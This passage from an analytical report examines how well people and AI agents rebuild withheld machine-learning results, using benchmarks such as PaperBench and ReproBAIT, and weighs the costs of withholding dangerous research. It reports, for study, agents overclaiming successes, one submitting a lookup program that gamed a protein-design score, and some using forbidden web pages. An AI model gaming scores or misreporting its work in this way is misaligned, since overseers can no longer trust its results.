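| Momentum, the share of each adjustment that carries over to the next | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Number of examples in each update | Given | Unclear | Given |
| Length of training | Missing | Given | Missing |

The paper clearly stated only 7 of the 16 settings that applied. It also left out the settings for augmentation, the random changes developers make to training images to add variety. Haibe-Kains and colleagues point out that such changes can considerably affect a model's performance.

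Replying in the same issue, McKinney and colleagues thanked their critics for noticing the omissions and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. This undermines Google's original position that the text had been sufficient. They still refused to release the code, explaining that much of the project used software Google had already published and that the rest mostly moved data around and managed training on Google's own computers.

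They gave several reasons for withholding the model too. Regulators might treat it as a medical device, which people could misuse without proper oversight. Its weights might reveal something about the patients whose X-rays were used to train it. They also wanted medical technology to remain "a sustainable venture". These reasons combined safety and business concerns, as did OpenAI's later reasons for hiding o1's chains of thought.

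The missing settings were easy to supply, but the data were not. Researchers could apply for access to the British X-rays. The American ones belonged to a hospital system, and Google had no right to share them, so outsiders could not repeat the American part of the study even with the addendum.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues did not report trying to rebuild the system, so their list shows which details were missing but not whether their absence would have prevented replication. A good team might have found workable settings by trial and error. Later writers could easily miss this distinction. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) mentions a "widely reported study" of breast cancer, apparently Google's, that others had deemed unreproducible.

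### Which omissions matter most

The best way to compare kinds of detail would be to remove them one at a time from a large set of papers, but nobody has done this. The table's ranking is therefore a judgement based on how often rebuilds failed without each kind, and the order of the third and fourth rows is especially uncertain.

| Rank | Missing detail | Evidence that it causes failure | Evidence that it matters less |
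|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and its cleaning | Gundersen and colleagues failed with all 5 papers whose data did not match, and with 3 of 4 that kept cleaned data private | Raff did about as well without public data |
| 2 | Evaluation procedure | Gundersen and colleagues failed with all 4 papers that did not explain how they divided the data | Only 4 papers |
| 3 | Hyperparameters | Raff failed with 62% of papers that omitted them and 28% of those that gave them | Gundersen and colleagues failed with only 2 of 6 |
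| 4 | Code-level choices | Gundersen and colleagues failed with 7 of 12 papers that described the implementation ambiguously | Plain PPO kept over 80% of its score |
| 5 | Description of the computer | No clear evidence | Raff found no significant effect |

The studies disagree less about data than they appear to, because they measured different things. Raff recorded whether any of a paper's datasets was public. Gundersen and colleagues had already excluded papers without public data, and asked whether the public version was the right one, which it may not be even when it is easy to download.

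The two studies conflict on hyperparameters, but six papers are too few to settle the matter. Even if Raff's 38% success rate for papers with missing settings were correct, a team would reproduce four or more out of six about 15% of the time. Training time also matters. A rebuilder can try hundreds of settings if a run takes minutes on a desktop, but Leahy could not because the run took a week.

Published settings can also be wrong. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning results, found seven papers whose released files gave a different setting from the one in the paper. The San Diego team had the same problem with AlphaChip.

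Compute comes last only because the table ranks descriptions, and having enough compute can still matter. Raff replicated none of the ten papers that needed a cluster, even though he had access to one. He suspects that the way a cluster is organised, such as how its machines are connected and its jobs scheduled, adds difficulties that papers do not explain.

Missing or ambiguous steps in the method itself are very common, though they do not fit neatly into any of the five rows. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 gaps that had troubled people trying to implement papers, mostly from public discussions of the papers' code. Gaps in the algorithm were the most frequent. Gaps in the training were fairly rare, partly because the team excluded routine hyperparameters from the start.

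Hyperparameters were more prominent in a larger study, *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which checked 8,921 details that experts considered necessary for reproducing 23 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these details, and missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of the gaps. Both studies counted missing details rather than failed rebuilds, so they show which omissions are common but not which ones most hinder replication.

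A rebuilder also has to work out which detail is missing, and this may be harder than supplying it. Collins's laser builders did not always know what to ask. Ma and colleagues tested 13 language models on finding and classifying the real gaps, and the best model scored 9.6% on average across the categories. When given the gap, it generated a request for the right information 80.6% of the time.

### Matching a number or making something that works

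Most of these studies test whether a second team can confirm a paper's published results. Someone who wants to misuse a method only needs it to work well enough, which is often much easier. *PaperDoctor* (2026) tested 167 plans for reproducing results from highly rated conference papers. The experiment ran in 132 cases, but only 19 of those produced the published number. The other 113 count as failed reproductions, though some may have produced a usable system.

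The first two rows of the ranking may therefore matter less for misuse than for science. A different test set changes the score without changing the system. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 wrote text about as well as the original, although they never had OpenAI's exact training data. A propagandist would not have cared whether the copy got the same perplexity on Penn Treebank, but would care much more about hyperparameters, code-level choices and computing power, because the training may produce nothing useful without them.

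Results that depend on a commercial language model show the same difference. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 such studies, found only five fit to reproduce, and reproduced two of those in part and none completely. One major cause of failure was that companies had withdrawn the models. Nobody can repeat the original measurement without the original model, but someone who only wants the method to work can try a newer one, which may well do better.

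Matching the reported score can also be too weak a test. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, one robot was supposed to swim, but a program could score about 130 by making it curl up and flail. PPO averaged 107 and TRPO 214, so someone rebuilding a method who looked only at the score might have believed that the flailing robot had learned to swim.

How useful an imperfect rebuild is depends on the result. A language model slightly worse than GPT-2 can still write spam, and Baker's laboratory solved real protein structures with a program less accurate than AlphaFold 2. But an exploit that is almost entirely correct may not work at all, so the kind of missing detail that would lower a robot's score by 15% could make a rebuilt software attack useless until somebody finds the detail.

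The omissions in these studies were mostly accidental. An author who withholds details deliberately can choose the ones replication most depends on, which should make withholding more effective if the author chooses well. But Gundersen and colleagues suspect that researchers often cannot tell which details matter. PPO's inventors, for example, described clipping in full and barely mentioned choices that mattered more, so a cautious author in their position might have hidden the clipping and published the rest.

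## How well AI agents rebuild results without the original code

Much of Leahy's work on GPT-2 and Raff's work on other people's papers was writing and debugging programs. AI agents, language models that can write and run code for hours without help, now do some of this work cheaply. How much time they save depends on what the authors withheld and how easily the agents can test their guesses.

### PaperBench

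The best-known test is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in April 2025. It tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference by writing all the code themselves. Agents could search the web but were not allowed to use the papers' original code or anyone else's replication. In 10 of 646 runs, an agent used a forbidden page, and the researchers scored those runs zero.

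For each paper, the team and one of the original authors broke the work down into a tree of requirements. The smallest ones, 8,316 in all, are scored as met or not met. They cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match. Each larger requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. A language model does the grading because a person would need tens of hours to grade each paper. An agent that scores 20% has met about a fifth of the requirements, by weight, and may not have replicated any paper.

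The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% when the team prevented it from finishing early. The team also recruited people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Their best attempts at three papers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

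Those scores are well out of date. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists 63.5% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, but doesn't show whether that score is for the full test or a shorter version that grades only the code. o1 had already scored 43.4% on the shorter version, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### One requirement in detail

One of the 20 papers, on "functional reward encodings", describes a way to train a program to handle tasks that were not part of its training. The method includes an encoder, a network that takes in rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the program is doing. The paper's grading tree has 437 requirements at its lowest level, and only seven of them concern the final results.

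One of the 437 specifies that the encoder should sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. If rewards run from −1 to 1, for example, a reward of 0.25 becomes 0.625 and goes into bin 20.

Suppose a paper mentioned only the 32 bins. The agent would have to guess the rest:

| Choice | Settled by "32 bins"? | What the full requirement adds |
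|---|---|---|
| Number of bins | Yes | |
| Width of each bin | No | All equal |
| Rounding | No | Down |
| Lowest and highest possible reward | No | Nothing |
| Where to put the highest reward | No | Nothing: the formula gives bin 32, but the bins run from 0 to 31 |

The last problem might well crash the program, so an agent would probably notice it quickly and could fix it with one line of code. A wrong guess about the range is harder to spot. If the agent assumed that rewards ran from −10 to 10 when they really ran from −1 to 1, every reward would fall into bins 14 to 17. The program would still run, but the encoder would receive four levels of reward instead of 32, and the agent would get a disappointing result with no error message to explain it.

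### Hiding more or less of the method

In *RECLAIM*, a test from autumn 2026, agents reproduced a smaller share of papers when less of the original material was available. The test groups 100 papers from a 2025 conference by what was released with them. The best agent in each group reproduced 14 of 34 papers that came with code, data and weights (41%), 9 of 33 that lacked weights (27%), and 5 of 33 that lacked code (15%). The groups contain different papers, so the ones without code may also have been harder for other reasons. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and the best of these would probably have done better. Agents find it much easier to rerun code that is known to work. Princeton HAL declared *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can rerun released code, solved after a run with Claude Opus 4.5.

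*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested whether agents could rebuild three biological AI tools. Agents received the training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. They also had the full paper describing the tool in half of the attempts, and only its abstract in the other half.

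The table shows the results for ProteinMPNN, a tool from 2022 that proposes an amino acid sequence for a given protein shape. A score of 100 means performance equal to the released tool's, and each figure is an average of three attempts.

| Agent | Abstract only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 |

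Hiding everything except the abstract lowered the average score by only about eight points. The original training code reached 89 in the same 12 hours, so Opus 5 scored higher working from the abstract than it would have by running that code unchanged. An attempt cost about $19.

The second tool designs molecules, and its developers have never released the code. All four agents roughly matched its score for about $13 an attempt, whether or not they had the paper. But the score measured only how many of the proposed molecules were chemically valid, which is a weak test of a tool meant to find useful ones.

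No agent convincingly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The original training code also scored zero within the 12 hours, so the agents may have lacked computing time rather than skill.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues also wanted to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. So a developer can stop some agents from helping to rebuild a tool, but anyone can download Kimi K3, whose rebuilt version came close to the released ProteinMPNN.

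Berkeley's FrontierCS 2 goes further by asking agents to improve on the original code. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers took the code for 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. Agents had five hours to write a better replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 cases and GPT-6 Astra in 22. Removing only the crucial part of a working program before publishing it may therefore delay a rebuilder by less than a day.

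### Where agents go wrong

Agents often give up early. In *RECLAIM*, failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time. On the 12 papers that needed the most computing, the four agents used only 6% of the available time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Newer agents also struggle with longer tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running finished models).

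Agents also struggle with choices that specialists make without writing them down. *PaperBenchX* (2026), from UniPat AI, tested ten agent set-ups, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 93 results from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Agents received the paper and the necessary scientific software, but still had to decide details such as a simulation's boundary conditions or the precision of a calculation. The best set-up fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results. Average partial scores ranged from 28% to 59%, so agents often made substantial progress but failed to establish the result.

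In 63 of the 400 *RECLAIM* attempts, the main failure was that the agent wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that succeeded after rebuilding a component usually checked it before spending much computing time. Agents using MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10 of their attempts.

A high score can also hide a failed rebuild. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match RFdiffusion3, but it had submitted a program that looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60% of the original's score, but almost none of its proteins contained beta sheets, a common structural feature present in 98 of 100 proteins from the original. Muthupandiyan and colleagues caught both problems because they checked more than the main score.

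People using agents also struggle to reproduce results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 conference papers. They fully reproduced 266 papers, but independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

These weaknesses may not last. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best models' detection rate for errors in policy research rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. Finding a mistake in a finished paper is easier than recognising one during a long experiment, but an agent could have a second model check its work. Developers can also train agents specifically for replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a fairly small model trained this way beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5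 on replication tasks it had not seen.

### What is still expensive to guess

Agents mainly reduce the cost of labour. Suppose, with mostly invented numbers, that a rebuilder has to try 100 versions of a method. A person needs two hours for each version and charges $100 an hour, while an agent charges $5 a version. The saving then depends on the computing cost of each trial:

| Computing per trial | Total with a person | Total with an agent | Saving |
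|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20,200 | $700 | 97% |
| $50,000, as for the Brown students' GPT-2 | $5,020,000 | $5,000,500 | 0.4% |

Agents therefore save little when each trial needs an expensive training run. Rebuilders can cut the cost by testing guesses on smaller models or stopping bad runs early, but this works only if settings that work in a small or short run also work in the full one.

Private data are a stronger barrier. An agent can search for a missing learning rate by trial and error, but it cannot recover a hospital's X-rays or Google's chip designs that way. The new tests barely measure how much this matters, because Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data and *RECLAIM* left out papers whose data were inaccessible. Where a good substitute exists, an agent may find or generate it, as the Brown students did with web pages.

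Physical experiments are slow because somebody has to carry them out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a 2025 study in which language models had failed to make novices better at laboratory work. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models give more accurate advice, which removes part of the difficulty, but they do not shorten a week-long experiment or give a beginner hands-on skill.

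The usefulness of a quick guess also depends on how easily it can be tested. Agents did most of the work in ECDSA.Fail, where a program scored every circuit, and public models readily found some of the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement once testers had named the file. In *PaperBenchX*, by contrast, a simulation could run without errors and give a plausible number for the wrong physical system. A theoretical attack on a cipher may also be hard to check if it is far too slow to run. The rebuilder then needs a proof or a careful estimate of the computing resources required, and a mistake in that estimate could go unnoticed.

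### Would deliberately redacted papers be harder?

Rebuilding a result from a redacted paper is probably harder than the rebuilding tested in PaperBench. Starace and colleagues rejected papers that lacked enough detail to replicate, and gave agents clarifications from the papers' authors. Somebody working from a redacted paper would have neither the detail nor the clarifications.

The agents may also have seen the answers during training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had a language model search all 72 attempts for signs that agents remembered details missing from their instructions. It found clear or possible signs in 24 attempts. Of these, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years. The abstract may have helped the agents partly by reminding them of a method they already knew. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found that agents rarely recognised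 anonymised studies, which suggests that memory does not fully explain their success. But those agents had the original code and data, so they had less need to remember anything.

However, several of these tests used models weaker than the best now available, and a determined group could make far more than three attempts. In a better test, researchers would take unpublished results, hide one detail at a time, and record how many hours and dollars an agent needed to match the original. The test of a closed-source molecule tool in *ReproBAIT* comes closest, but agents passed it so easily from the abstract that it could not show whether the rest of the paper would have helped them.

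## Who gains from the delay, and what withholding costs

A two-month delay can greatly help a company that is installing a fix but do nothing for people who have no fix to install. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) sets out how an author might judge whether publishing a result would help attackers or defenders more. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science. An author could therefore conclude that publication slightly favours attackers and still be right to publish.

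### What publication adds for each side

Publication gives attackers little if they could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe don't excuse publication on the grounds that another group would soon publish the same thing, as researchers often argue. They want authors to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is sensible for setting a norm, but it doesn't help predict how long a secret will last. Google urged other teams to withhold their quantum circuits, but Schrottenloher published his anyway.

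Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything they need, but with others they still have to find money, equipment and missing skills. Even research on defences can help them, since a detector's design shows what the detector looks for.

A warning helps defenders most when it reveals a weakness they did not know they had, and least when the misuse is obvious. It also helps only if somebody works on a defence, an effective defence is possible, and that defence reaches the people who need it. Shevlane and Dafoe offer no formula for weighing these factors, so two careful authors could still disagree about the same paper.

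### Why software flaws are a poor guide

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay by comparing it with practice in that field. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, much less time than OpenAI took.

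Shevlane and Dafoe think openness suits software flaws for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Attackers are also quite likely to find a flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The table compares software with their other examples.

| Knowledge | Best defence | How the defence spreads |
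|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch | Automatic updates |
| A weakness in locks that share a master key, published in 2003 | Different locks | By hand, building by building |
| How to make a dangerous virus | A vaccine, if one is possible (HIV still has none) | Vaccination |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none | |
| How to imitate a person's voice | People stop trusting voices on the telephone | A slow change of habits |

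AI misuse often resembles the last example. Criminals have used AI-generated speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

A program that detects fakes might help, but somebody would have to pay for it and run it on private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers who have a copy of the detector can also discard every fake it catches. Grover's creators tried this with articles from their fake-news model and found the remaining ones harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of those articles. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

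Software no longer fits their description as well as it did in 2020, because maintainers have still not patched most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The unnamed cryptographic weaknesses are more like the locks, because organisations have to replace the affected methods system by system. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing them in their own critical systems before their mid-2027 deadline, but few organisations have as many engineers.

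### What two months are worth

Suppose a fix reaches 10% of vulnerable systems each month, starting on the day of the announcement. If the authors publish everything and attackers can strike at once, no systems have the fix when attacks begin. If missing details delay the attackers by two months, 20% have it. If no fix exists, the delay only postpones the harm.

Systems still waiting for a fix also benefit from the delay, because they spend less time exposed. With immediate full publication, an average of 50 out of 100 systems are exposed over ten months, for a total of 500 system-months. After a two-month delay, 80 systems are exposed at first and none eight months later, for a total of 320 system-months. The next table shows the same calculation for a slower and a faster fix.

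| Systems fixed each month | Fixed before attacks begin | Exposure with full publication | Exposure with a two-month delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5,000 system-months | 4,802 | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 500 | 320 | 36% |
| 50% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A short delay helps most when defenders work fast. Of the flaws Anthropic reported, maintainers patched about 100 a month between May and November 2026, or roughly 2% of the number still unpatched in November. At that rate, they would patch only about 4% of the remaining flaws during two more months of secrecy, though they may be fixing the most serious ones first.

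The example also assumes that defenders work as fast without the withheld details. If withholding them slowed the fix from 10% of systems a month to 7%, total exposure would be about 528 system-months, slightly more than with full publication. An author who withholds a detail to slow attackers needs to know how much defenders depend on it.

### Does withholding stop less skilled people?

Most people known to have rebuilt a withheld result were experts or had a lot of money or computing power. Even the Brown students, who were new to language models, trained their copy with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. These cases are therefore weak evidence about ordinary criminals. Someone who tries and fails to rebuild a fraud tool does not publish a paper about it, so nobody knows how many people the omissions stopped.

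Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Different parts of a result help different people:

- A new idea helps very capable researchers who would not quite have reached it themselves.
- Code helps less capable people most, because experts could write their own from the paper.
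- Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

Withholding a published paper's code and weights mainly hinders people with less skill or money. This partly answers Burdges's objection that a well-funded attacker can always hire someone to reproduce a result. Shevlane and Dafoe think it is a mistake to judge secrecy only by the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

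The usual reply is that one expert can remove the barrier for everyone by releasing a working version. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a publication without practical tools often prompts further work that makes its findings easier to apply. Partnership on AI warns of such a case, in which a student reconstructs a system from the parts its makers thought safe to publish and then goes public.

A public release becomes more likely as more teams become able to rebuild a result. Suppose 20 teams can do so, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its version private. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 versions stay private is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Several groups withheld their copies of GPT-2, but one team released a copy to everyone.

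The reply is strongest when the expert's version is ready to use, which is nearly true of a language model that comes with its weights. It is weaker when a user still needs a laboratory or a quantum computer. Unskilled people may also have to wait much longer than experts, as they did for an easy-to-use version of Face2Face.

AI agents make lack of skill a less reliable safeguard. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) warns that agents can connect general-purpose models, specialised biological software and automated laboratories, which may let less experienced people turn a design into a physical product. Agents in the *ReproBAIT* tests rebuilt two biological tools cheaply without the original code, so withholding code probably stops fewer beginners now than it did in 2019.

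### Who pays for the secrecy

Withholding a method has drawbacks even when the method stays secret. Outsiders may be unable to check the claim, which is why the argument over Google's chip-placement method has lasted for years. They also cannot build on the work or find its mistakes.

Withholding methods especially harms cryptographers, because they trust a system only after many people have failed to break it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own testing similarly, writing that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But when an attempt succeeds and the method stays secret, other cryptographers do not learn which designs to avoid.

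People who rely on the affected systems also do not know whether they are at risk. The Rupture Brief points out that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, so bitcoin owners cannot tell whether their coins are safe.

Those who know the secret can protect their own systems first. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that only two companies, and the officials who advise them on disclosure, will know which parts of the internet's security are weak. A government could also, in principle, use such a weakness to read other countries' messages.

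When a company withholds a method, its competitors lose access too. An outside reviewer who could see the withheld material could judge better than the public whether safety was the real reason.

Withholding may also harm researchers. Partnership on AI describes one who gets no credit for a discovery kept secret for safety, and another who joins a less careful organisation because it lets its staff publish everything. Partnership on AI suggests that authors could publish a hash of a withheld paper, or deposit the paper with a journal, to prove later that they had the result first.

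### Giving the details to vetted applicants

Authors can also leave the details out of the paper but share them with vetted people. Wittmann and colleagues did this for a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, about how companies that make DNA to order check those orders for dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers found weaknesses in the checks, worked confidentially with partners on solutions for ten months, and announced nothing until the fixes were in wide use. This gave defenders time to act before attackers knew there were weaknesses to look for.

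The researchers then had to decide how much to publish. Some of the officials and specialists they consulted wanted everything in the open so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. The researchers settled on a scheme run by IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on biological safety:

1. They sorted the data and code into tiers by how much harm each could do, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
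2. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
4. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, before they receive anything.

IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme permanently. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

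| | Leaving details out | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check the result | Only someone who rebuilds it | Approved researchers |
| Who decides | The authors | An outside committee |
| Continuing cost | Little | Reviewing requests and storing the material |
| How the secret may get out | Somebody rebuilds the result | Somebody rebuilds it, or an approved user leaks it |

The main advantage of vetted access is that legitimate researchers don't have to wait for somebody to rebuild a result from the published paper. It doesn't make the result any harder to rebuild. Microsoft gives no figures for applications, refusals or leaks, so it is too early to say how well the committee tells honest applicants from dishonest ones.

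DNA screening was also an unusually suitable case because the researchers knew which companies had to make the repairs. Partnership on AI points out that nobody is clearly responsible for fixing people's tendency to believe realistic fake videos. Anyone can claim to be working on a detector, and checking those claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

Even for DNA screening, the fix has not reached everyone. Microsoft reported in June 2026 that most screening was still voluntary and that standards varied between companies. A longer delay has no benefit once every company willing to install a fix has done so. Microsoft supports a US Senate bill that would make screening mandatory, which might improve safety more than several more months of secrecy.

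In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiered access to software. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the plan as having four levels of risk, with checks on users that range from none to a review of each project with oversight by the user's institution. Developers can also let people use a model online without releasing its weights, which may widen access while keeping control.

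The summary's author, an academic at the University of Virginia, likes the plan but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Promotion committees took years to start rewarding researchers for open software, and most would not give similar credit for a restricted release. Somebody also has to pay to keep an online service running.

A companion proposal by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues would restrict data instead, with five tiers that mainly affect new data on viruses. Two biological models trained without certain viral data performed much worse on tasks involving viruses, which fits the evidence that data are among the hardest things for a rebuilder to replace. But scientists need to share such data quickly during an outbreak, when committees and agreements would hinder them most.

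### Rules for authors and conferences

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

| For | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report each paper's contribution, possible consequences and computing needs; discuss consequences openly |
| Research leaders | Review possible harm early in a project; praise people who point it out |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences; have a separate panel assess risky papers |

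The separate panel would include experts from several fields and look for ways to publish a risky paper, such as removing parts, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI advises against judging a paper only by the dangers its authors list, since this would encourage them to hide the worst ones. It also warns that such reviews could create a false sense of security.

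The recommendation to report how much computing a project used has a drawback when the result is dangerous. Defenders can use the figure to estimate who could repeat the project, but a rebuilder can also use it to decide how much to budget.

Conference rules may now conflict for authors who withhold details. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, requires enough information to reproduce the results. It also asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards that control their use, and to follow the affected system's disclosure procedure when they expose a security flaw. Authors can satisfy the reproduction rule with a description instead of code, but a cautious author may want to withhold any description good enough to reproduce a dangerous result.

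NeurIPS reviewers must keep any code they receive confidential, so authors could let them check a result in private. But after acceptance, the conference expects authors to share the code with other researchers. It accepts code that others cannot run for reasons such as special hardware or commercial software, but its examples do not include danger.

Institutions have little guidance if they want to decide, before a paper is submitted, whether to disclose hazardous biological findings. RAND, a research organisation, reports that many have no systematic way to make that decision, and it has drafted a two-part assessment for scientists, funders and research managers.
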